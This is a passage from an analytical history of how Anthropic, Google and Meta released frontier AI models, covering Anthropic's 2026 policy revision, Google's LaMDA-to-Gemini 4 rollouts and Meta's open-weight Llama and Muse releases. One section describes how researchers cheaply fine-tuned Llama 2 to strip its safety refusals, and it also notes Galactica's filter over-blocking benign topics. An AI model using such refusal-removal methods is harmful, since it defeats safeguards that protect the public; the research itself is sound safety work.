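On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It called this a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

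The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold. For more advanced abilities, it recommends stricter measures to everyone but does not bind itself to them. It promises a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

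Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. The promises do not cover a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

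This resembles Anthropic's conduct in 2022, when it held Claude back until another company released a chatbot. A company that waits only while others wait can keep a joint pause going but will not start one, and if every developer adopts the same condition, each can keep waiting for evidence about the others. To address this, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. In June 2026, the month it released Fable 5, it called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, which the Center for AI Safety described as a proposal for the industry to slow down collectively.

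The revision also allows Anthropic to consider the gap between Claude and rival models again, which the first version had ruled out. Anthropic may now defend releasing a dangerous model partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger other developers already pose. To do so, it must publish what it knows about competitors and obtain approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

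An Anthropic employee defending the change wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. As in the frontier dispute, the text gave Anthropic more freedom than many supporters had thought.

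In *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety replied that weaker commitments speed up AI development, which in turn gives companies a reason to weaken them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

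Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could do harm depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the summer of 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that this belief makes it easier for the company to compromise on safety to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh wrote that the company first doubted whether it should build more capable models at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined after Claude 3 and knew the first part of this history only second-hand, but could observe how reluctant the company was to make any decision that risked falling behind.

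Anthropic still showed some restraint after the February change, giving its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations in April 2026. It also kept editing the policy and had issued four more versions by 8 July.

### The statement of November 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. The Center for AI Safety then organised a public statement against Anthropic, which was published on 18 November, the day before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

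*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said they all saw the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

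The number of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but most of them have no inside knowledge of its decisions, and a few run or helped found other AI companies. "Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained, but it reasonably describes how the company stopped trying to stay behind the frontier. The statement's main charge also covers more than public release. A company can use AI to build better AI internally, and a rule about when to release a model would not restrict that.

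In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The best evidence of such a race is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But a rival that copied the 2026 version of Anthropic's framework would be promising to pause only when it was clearly ahead or its competitors were already being careful.

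## Google's caution over LaMDA and the launch of Bard

Google also had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, and had it for longer than Anthropic had Claude. It announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. 9to5Google reported at the time that no Google product used LaMDA yet, but that the company was working towards adding it to its voice assistant, search engine and office software. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of a race, while Google cited the risk of bad answers and the harm they could do to its reputation.

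### What Google wrote about LaMDA's safety

Google published the technical details in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters, trained on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages. The researchers scored the models on quality, safety and groundedness. Quality meant that answers made sense, fitted the conversation and were interesting. Safety meant that answers followed a list of rules, for example against harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Groundedness was the share of answers about the outside world that an authoritative source supported.

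To make LaMDA safer, the researchers asked crowdworkers to hold about 8,000 conversations with it. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive subjects, and in some the worker tried to provoke a bad answer. Other workers rated each answer against safety rules, and the researchers used these ratings to train LaMDA to score its own drafts, so that the system could discard those that looked unsafe and pick the best of the rest. They also trained it to look up facts. In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft suggested that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career ended before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA dropped the claim and mentioned her Japanese flower arranging instead.

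Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. The extra training improved both, though Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that on safety and groundedness their models were "still far from the crowdworkers' performance". Known sources supported 73.2% of the answers that made claims about the world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a teaching demonstration, about 30% of its responses contained facts that testers could not trace. The team described their work as a recipe for eventually making versions ready for products.

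Google's researchers also noted a weakness in their testing. Most of the people who tried to break LaMDA found common problems but missed rare ones, some of which could be severe. The researchers thought testing would be better if it ran continuously, at scale, and with more varied participants. OpenAI made much the same observation about GPT-3 and treated it as a reason to put models in front of users. Google published its observation in early 2022 but took more than a year to do the same.

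### AI Test Kitchen

Google first let outsiders use LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which it announced in May 2022. According to 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*, people could join a waiting list from August. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that small groups of Android users in the United States would get access first, followed by iPhone users some weeks later. The app reached New Zealand in October, when Google (2022) told people there that the demonstrations "aren't finished products" and that it felt "a great responsibility to get this right".

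The three demonstrations let users name a place and explore it in the imagination, name a goal for LaMDA to break into smaller tasks, or talk with it about dogs. Google had made what it called key safety improvements before opening the list, and it asked users for feedback. This was a staged release with hosted access, and Google already accepted that developers learn from users. But the narrow demonstrations limited what it could learn. OpenAI discovered unexpected misuse of GPT-3 because its customers could build their own applications, while users of Google's demonstrations had few ways to use LaMDA unexpectedly.

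In the summer of 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA was sentient and released transcripts of conversations with it. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people tend to attribute personality to such systems. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that Google put Lemoine on leave in early June for breaking confidentiality, and that a spokesperson said there was no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it". Google dismissed him in July. Because almost nobody outside the company could try LaMDA and judge for themselves, many people first heard of it through edited transcripts and a company denial, which is a poor way for a society to get used to a technology.

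### The reasons Google gave, then and later

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, spoke at a conference on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch. He wanted the company to be thoughtful about an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At a company-wide meeting that month, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that giving wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a startup, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to an account obtained by CNBC and excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* (2022).

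TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that Dean and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, both said Google could build such a product. Pichai also told the meeting that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search. So the executives were already preparing to act while they defended the delay.

Pichai has since explained the delay several times. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in October 2025, he credited OpenAI for going first and said that Google's chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. He thought Google would probably have launched it a few months later in a different world. In April 2026, he discussed the delay in Cheeky Pint's podcast interview *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai* (2026). PPC Land reported him as saying that Google had "even conceived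 the product" that became ChatGPT, but that the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic", and that years of rigorous measurement in Search had raised the company's standard for an acceptable product. He has also said that Google did not have a fully trained chat version at the time.

These explanations agree on the main point. Whether the executives cited the quality bar set by Search or Google's reputation for correct answers, the constraint was that people expect Google to be right. According to CNBC, Dean also named toxicity as a concern at the December meeting, and LaMDA's safety scores from eleven months earlier support it. The explanations are less consistent about readiness. In 2022 the executives stressed that Google had the capability and was choosing to be careful, while Pichai later described a product that Google had not finished. Both could be true of a strong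 model without enough training as a chatbot, which is roughly how Google's own researchers had described LaMDA. Google's circumstances had also changed. In December 2022 it needed to reassure staff that it was not behind, and by 2026 it could safely say that it had been.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait, which none of these explanations includes. Its main business, search, earns money by showing advertisements beside links, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them. Its executives' statements don't show how much this influenced the company's decision.

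### From ChatGPT to Bard

In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved teams onto AI products. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" for faster fairness and ethics reviews. If the report is accurate, Google changed its release standard before it had a finished chatbot.

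Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. It ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and only a group of trusted testers could use it at first. Pichai promised that Google would use their feedback and its own tests to make sure the answers met a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness, the three measures from the LaMDA paper. An advertisement for the launch showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Dean had warned of this kind of reputational damage less than two months earlier, and it happened before the public could use Bard.

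Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list, and labelled it an experiment. This was 43 days after announcing Bard and a week after Claude and GPT-4 came out. LaMDA had taken 15 months to go from its announcement to a waiting list for three demonstrations, and competition evidently made the wait for Bard shorter.

Google also limited the damage from wrong answers by keeping Bard apart from its search engine and calling it experimental. This let the company release something less reliable than its main product without promising the same accuracy. Fortune (2023) reported in April that Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, had taken pains to explain that "Bard is not Search". The separation did not improve the answers. Google had by then moved Bard from LaMDA to a larger model, PaLM, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group,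 still found it easy to trick Bard into producing misinformation.

### The overruled risk review

Bloomberg reported in April 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, that many Google employees had thought Bard was not ready to launch. Employees who tested Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy". One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could result in serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

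According to Bloomberg, members of Google's AI governance team then concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and their head, Jen Gennai, overruled them in March. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in research, product and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch with more safeguards and suitable disclaimers.

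Some of Bloomberg's sources had grievances against Google, which they said had sidelined ethics work. But Google did not deny in its reply that reviewers had raised serious risks or that it launched Bard anyway. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether the safeguards were enough. Google called the launch limited and experimental, which is close to OpenAI's reasoning for iterative deployment, though OpenAI had argued for this approach in advance, whereas Google adopted it in a hurry, under pressure from a rival and over the objections of people it employed to judge the risk.

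### Experimental labels and the missing model card

Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023 and released the first of its Gemini models that December. It often labelled new versions "experimental" or "preview". On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an experimental version without a model card, and within days offered it free to users of the Gemini app.

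Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was meant to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the production launch. OpenAI describes iterative deployment in almost the same words. Google's approach also meant that millions of people could use a model before the company had published its safety results.

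Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google released a card later that month, which Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called "meager". According to Fortune, Google said it would issue a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

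In May Google replaced the experimental version with one labelled a preview, according to its revised model card. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the model's public release. By then Google was learning from early release, as its policy intended, but outsiders had to wait until the model was already in wide use to check the company's safety claims.

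The labels can also last a long time. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. When it announced its next flagship seven months later, *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*, a post on the developer site EveryDev.ai, pointed out that 3.1 Pro was still a preview. The "preview" label had once warned users that a model was unfinished, but it had become normal for a product that businesses relied on.

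### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

By late 2025 Google had given up the separation between chatbot and search engine that had protected it in 2023. Its AI Overviews, which put generated answers at the top of search results, had 2 billion users a month, and the Gemini app had more than 650 million. On 18 November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced that Gemini 3 would go into Search, the Gemini app and Google's developer services that day. It was the first time Search had received a new Gemini model on the day of its release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published the same month, states that it includes more essential information than earlier cards. A separate report covered tests under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024.

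Google's next flagship model was delayed. In May 2026 Pichai said that a major model would come in June, and Google tested Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners but never released it. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, cites earlier reporting that poor morale among Google DeepMind's staff contributed to the delay. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models. Version 3.8 came three weeks after the previous release, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

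Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to everyone but limited its Cyber version, which looks for security flaws in software, to members of the Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes this as a head start for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, because the skills that help them fix flaws would also help attackers. The programme had more than 650 partners at launch.

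Google then used Fairwind for its most capable general models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to a small group of defenders, while taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. On 13 October it opened Argon to developers, businesses, and subscribers to its AI Ultra and AI Pro plans, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). The same day, Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa explained the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

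The fuller document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also came out in October and runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and testing by outsiders. Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Google gave the public far more information than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published it within about a month of Argon's first outside use.

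A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed on 28 October, again for Fairwind members only. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google wanted to gather feedback and "iterate on guardrails" before a broad release, and that it had not yet published a technical report. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that the model was open to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, explained that consumers needed a subscription to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. To use the model in Search, they also had to be adults in supported countries, and daily limits applied.

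### Which parts of incremental release Google adopted

Google adopted early release most clearly. It opened Bard 22 months after announcing LaMDA, but paying customers got Argon 13 days after its announcement, and Google's staff had already been using it for some weeks when it was announced. Google will still hold a model back, as it did with the abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro, though the reported reasons have more to do with internal troubles than with danger to the public.

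Whether Google's steps are small depends on which models one compares. Google updates its Flash models often and by modest amounts. At the top of the range, it went nearly a year between the launches of Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with one intermediate version in February. Then it moved from Argon to Carbon in four weeks, and Franzen gives their scores on a widely used index of model ability as 50 and 59. That was a big jump for Google's customers but only a small advance over the best rival models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which already scored 58 and 57.

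Google has reversed its approach to public release twice. It kept LaMDA from nearly everyone, then made Gemini 2.5 Pro free and put Gemini 3 into the world's most used search engine on its first day. Since September 2026, its best models have gone first to selected defenders and then to paying users. This is still a staged release aimed at broad access, closer to OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 than of ChatGPT. But users without a subscription, who make up most of the public that incremental release is supposed to help adapt, no longer get the newest model immediately.

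Argon and Carbon each spent 13 days with the defenders before access widened. Google says it uses such periods to improve its safeguards. Two weeks with skilled testers may well be enough to catch an obvious failure, but it leaves little time to find the rare and severe ones that Google's researchers said in 2022 their testers tended to miss.

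## Meta's releases from Galactica to Llama 4 and Muse

While Google kept LaMDA behind a waiting list, Meta was letting the public try experimental language models. From 2023 it also let people download the weights of its best models, which OpenAI had not done since GPT-2. In April 2026 Meta launched its leading model without publishing the weights. It resumed publishing weights in August, but not those of its most capable model.

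| Date | Release | Largest weights published | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | 175 billion parameters, on request | Adults in the United States, through a web demo |
| November 2022 | Galactica | 120 billion | Anyone, through a demo that lasted three days |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | 65 billion | Approved researchers, then anyone after a leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence |
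| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 70 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 400 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence, with limits in the European Union |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | None at launch | Users of Meta's assistant and selected partners |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Anyone |
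| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | None | Users of Meta's hosted services |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence |

### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta released a public demo of BlenderBot 3 in the United States on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. Within days, users had led it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to criticise Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but that public demos were important for building robust systems. OpenAI gave much the same reason for releasing ChatGPT. Meta kept the demo running, but few people found BlenderBot interesting enough to keep using.

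In mid-November, Meta then released Galactica, a model for scientists, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, users quickly got it to write authoritative-sounding text on racist or otherwise offensive subjects. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, called its false information dangerous. The content filter also blocked too much, refusing requests for text on "racism" and "AIDS". Meta's researchers had tested Galactica for toxicity and bias before the launch, and it had done better than several other language models.

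Meta took down the Galactica demo on 17 November. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that it was no longer possible to have fun "by casually misusing it". ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also produced plausible falsehoods, but the public embraced it. OpenAI had warned users about this weakness in its launch post, while Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientific writing, where invented facts are especially damaging.

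Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that people had treated Galactica as a product when it was a research project, that its answers contained fewer fabrications than other models' did, and that Meta had failed to publish a guide to responsible use with it. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she said. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, also wanted a more careful release. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he suggested testing the benefits and harms in limited-access trials before a public demo. He thought people had judged Galactica more harshly because they distrusted Meta, and noted that Stability AI had met little criticism for releasing an image generator with few safeguards.

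Meta released Galactica to the public early and received useful criticism within three days. It then closed the demo, whereas OpenAI left ChatGPT online and kept changing it. A company learns less from early release if it cannot tolerate the embarrassment, which Google's executives also feared. Meta withdrew only the website. It said at the time, in a statement quoted by Computing, that the models remained available to researchers.

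### The LLaMA leak

Meta restricted access to its next release. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations could apply for the weights under a noncommercial licence. When someone asked why Meta required an application form, LeCun answered that after Galactica people "threw vitriol at our face".

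About a week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened next. People put copies on the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. One user ran the largest version on a single specialised chip. Simon Willison, a software developer, got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the same version into a chatbot that users prompted to write hate speech, though he said his copy was a legitimate download.

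The licence did restrict law-abiding users. Researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and withheld its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. The restriction therefore delayed the people Meta had wanted to help but did little to stop anyone else. One careless or dishonest recipient was enough to defeat the application process, as had happened with Stable Diffusion the year before.

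In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given how little protection the release had. Meta still made its next model available to almost everyone, rather than keeping it on its own servers as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

### Why a developer cannot correct an open-weight release

When a developer fixes a flaw in a hosted model, all its users get the fix at once, but people who have downloaded a model's weights have to choose to switch to the better version. People who want to use the flaw have the least reason to switch. Meta's takedown requests in 2023 could remove LLaMA from some websites but not from computers that already had a copy.

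A developer that releases its weights also gives up the kind of request records from which OpenAI learned how people misused GPT-3. Meta can't see what people type into a downloaded model, so it has to learn about misuse from published research, online forums and the press. It does learn other things from releasing weights, such as how outside programmers made LLaMA run on ordinary hardware within weeks.

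People who download a model's weights can also remove its safety training. A model acquires most of its knowledge when its developer first trains it to predict text. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples and human ratings so that it answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. This fine-tuning mostly changes what the model will do and leaves its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model again on examples in which it complies. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this in 2023 to the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's next release. They trained a small set of additional numbers instead of adjusting all the weights, which kept the cost low. With one graphics processor and less than $200 per model, they cut the 70-billion-parameter version's refusals to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and its scores on tests of general ability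 hardly changed.

Their result measures whether a model will comply with harmful requests, not how dangerous its answers are. A model that agrees to help with a weapon may still give useless advice, and the Llama 2 models knew much less than later ones. But the result means that refusals are weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release. Before release, a developer has to ask what the model could do for someone who has removed the refusals, because the developer can't act on the answer afterward.

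### Llama 2, Llama 3 and their licences

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and companies could now use the models commercially for free. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. It also forbade using the models' output to improve competing models. Because of such terms, many programmers deny that the Llama models are open source, which normally means that anyone may use the software for any purpose, and "open-weight" is a more accurate term.

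Meta published much more about safety than it had with Galactica. Its technical paper described safety training and attempts by more than 350 people to provoke bad answers, and Meta included the guide to responsible use whose absence Pineau had regretted. Meta also held back a version with 34 billion parameters because its staff had not had time to do enough of this testing. This was a small case of staged release, at the only point when Meta could still decide against releasing the model.

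Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On 23 July it added Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and could compete with leading hosted models. Meta now allowed developers to use the output to improve other models, as long as they put "Llama" in the new model's name. To test for dangerous abilities, Meta compared people who had the model and the web with people who had only the web, on tasks related to cyberattacks and to planning chemical or biological attacks. It found that having the model gave no significant advantage.

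Llama 3.1 offered little new to users of hosted chatbots, because GPT-4 was already more than a year old, but it was a much bigger advance over the models that anyone could download. The comparison with downloadable models is more useful for judging the risk of an open-weight release. The release was also valuable to researchers and small companies because they could not download a comparable model elsewhere.

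### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg's essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1, gave business reasons as well as reasons of principle for releasing models openly. He argued that developers want models they can adapt, run privately and keep using whatever a supplier decides. Meta had long resented Apple's control over what its apps could do on iPhones, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's AI. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models (Fortune, 2025). Meta would therefore not lose its main product by giving weights away, as OpenAI and Anthropic would. He expected competition to stay so close that opening one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

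Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would cause less accidental harm because many people could inspect them, as with open-source software. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet read a model's weights and correct them the way a programmer can read and correct faulty code.

TIME reported that he relied on a balance of power to limit deliberate misuse. If everyone has similar models, he argued, governments and large companies can run more of them and so keep "less sophisticated actors" in check. This is plausible for spam, fraud and some hacking, where defenders can use the same tools on a larger scale. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, since a government with more computing power still needs vaccines, hospitals and time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who later also criticised OpenAI's gradual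 rollouts, told TIME that some large actors are themselves the danger. He expected the most authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that its terms prohibited such use, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The second argument is stronger, because Meta had no means of enforcing its terms against a foreign army. By then Chinese companies were also publishing the weights of strong models, which made it harder to argue that Meta could keep such models from anyone just by withholding its own.

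Meta's most persuasive reply was that its models gave attackers little beyond what they could find on the web. But that claim depends on a particular model's abilities, so it has to be tested again as models become more capable. Zuckerberg accepted this. According to Fortune, he said on a podcast in 2024 that open-sourcing AI might become unsafe if its abilities changed significantly. He did not say then how Meta would recognise such a change.

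### The Frontier AI Framework

In February 2025, Meta published the Frontier AI Framework, the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit the year before. It starts with catastrophic outcomes in two areas and works back to the abilities that would cause them. In cybersecurity, the outcomes include breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software before defenders can fix them. In chemistry and biology, they include helping people with little skill make known weapons, and helping experts make more lethal biological ones. Staff and outside specialists describe how an attacker might cause each outcome, then assess how much a model would help.

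| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards any of the attacks | Release it, with suitable safeguards |
| High | Help significantly, but not enough for an attacker to carry one out | Not release it until safeguards lower the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enable an attack, in a way that safeguards cannot prevent | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

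With the framework, Meta had a clearer written condition for withholding a model than any other developer of open-weight models. The word "uniquely" weakens that condition, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if the attacker could do as well with something already available. As other companies release stronger open-weight models, a Meta model of a given ability becomes less likely to count as critical, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Anthropic accepted a similar argument a year later, when it began to consider what rivals' models already made possible.

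How well the safeguards work also depends on how the model is released. Safeguards for a hosted model can include filters and monitoring. If the weights can be downloaded, most of the protection has to come from training, which users can undo, or from removing dangerous material from the training data. A model that is a moderate risk on Meta's servers could therefore be a high risk once its weights are released.

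### Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but both divide them among specialised parts and use only 17 billion at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run them. A third model, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta used it to help train Maverick and said it outscored several leading rivals on tests, but never released it. The licence kept the limit of 700 million users and did not grant rights to people and companies based in the European Union, so the release was less public than the word "open" suggested. In the model card, Meta reported no plausible risk of the models enabling catastrophic cyberattacks. It did not publish a technical paper as detailed as those for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

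The Llama 4 launch is remembered mainly for a dispute about a leaderboard. LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, ranked Maverick second. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The downloadable version came about 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. LeCun, who had left the company by then, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

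Because Meta had published the weights, anyone could run them, find that they performed worse than the ranking implied, and show others how to repeat the comparison. Outsiders could not check the claims about Behemoth this way. The disappointment also weakened the case for Meta's strategy, because Zuckerberg had predicted a year earlier that future Llama models would "become the most advanced in the industry".

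### The turn of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. On 30 July he published a letter about building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, for everyone's personal use. He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* treats the wording as a significant change, because openness had been the main difference between Llama and its competitors.

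Zuckerberg's letter is consistent with his 2024 reservation that a big enough rise in ability might rule out open release. But Meta had not announced that any model had crossed a threshold in its framework. It had just released a disappointing model and was spending heavily to catch up, which also gave it a commercial reason to keep its next models closed. Zuckerberg cited safety, but it is unclear from the letter alone whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

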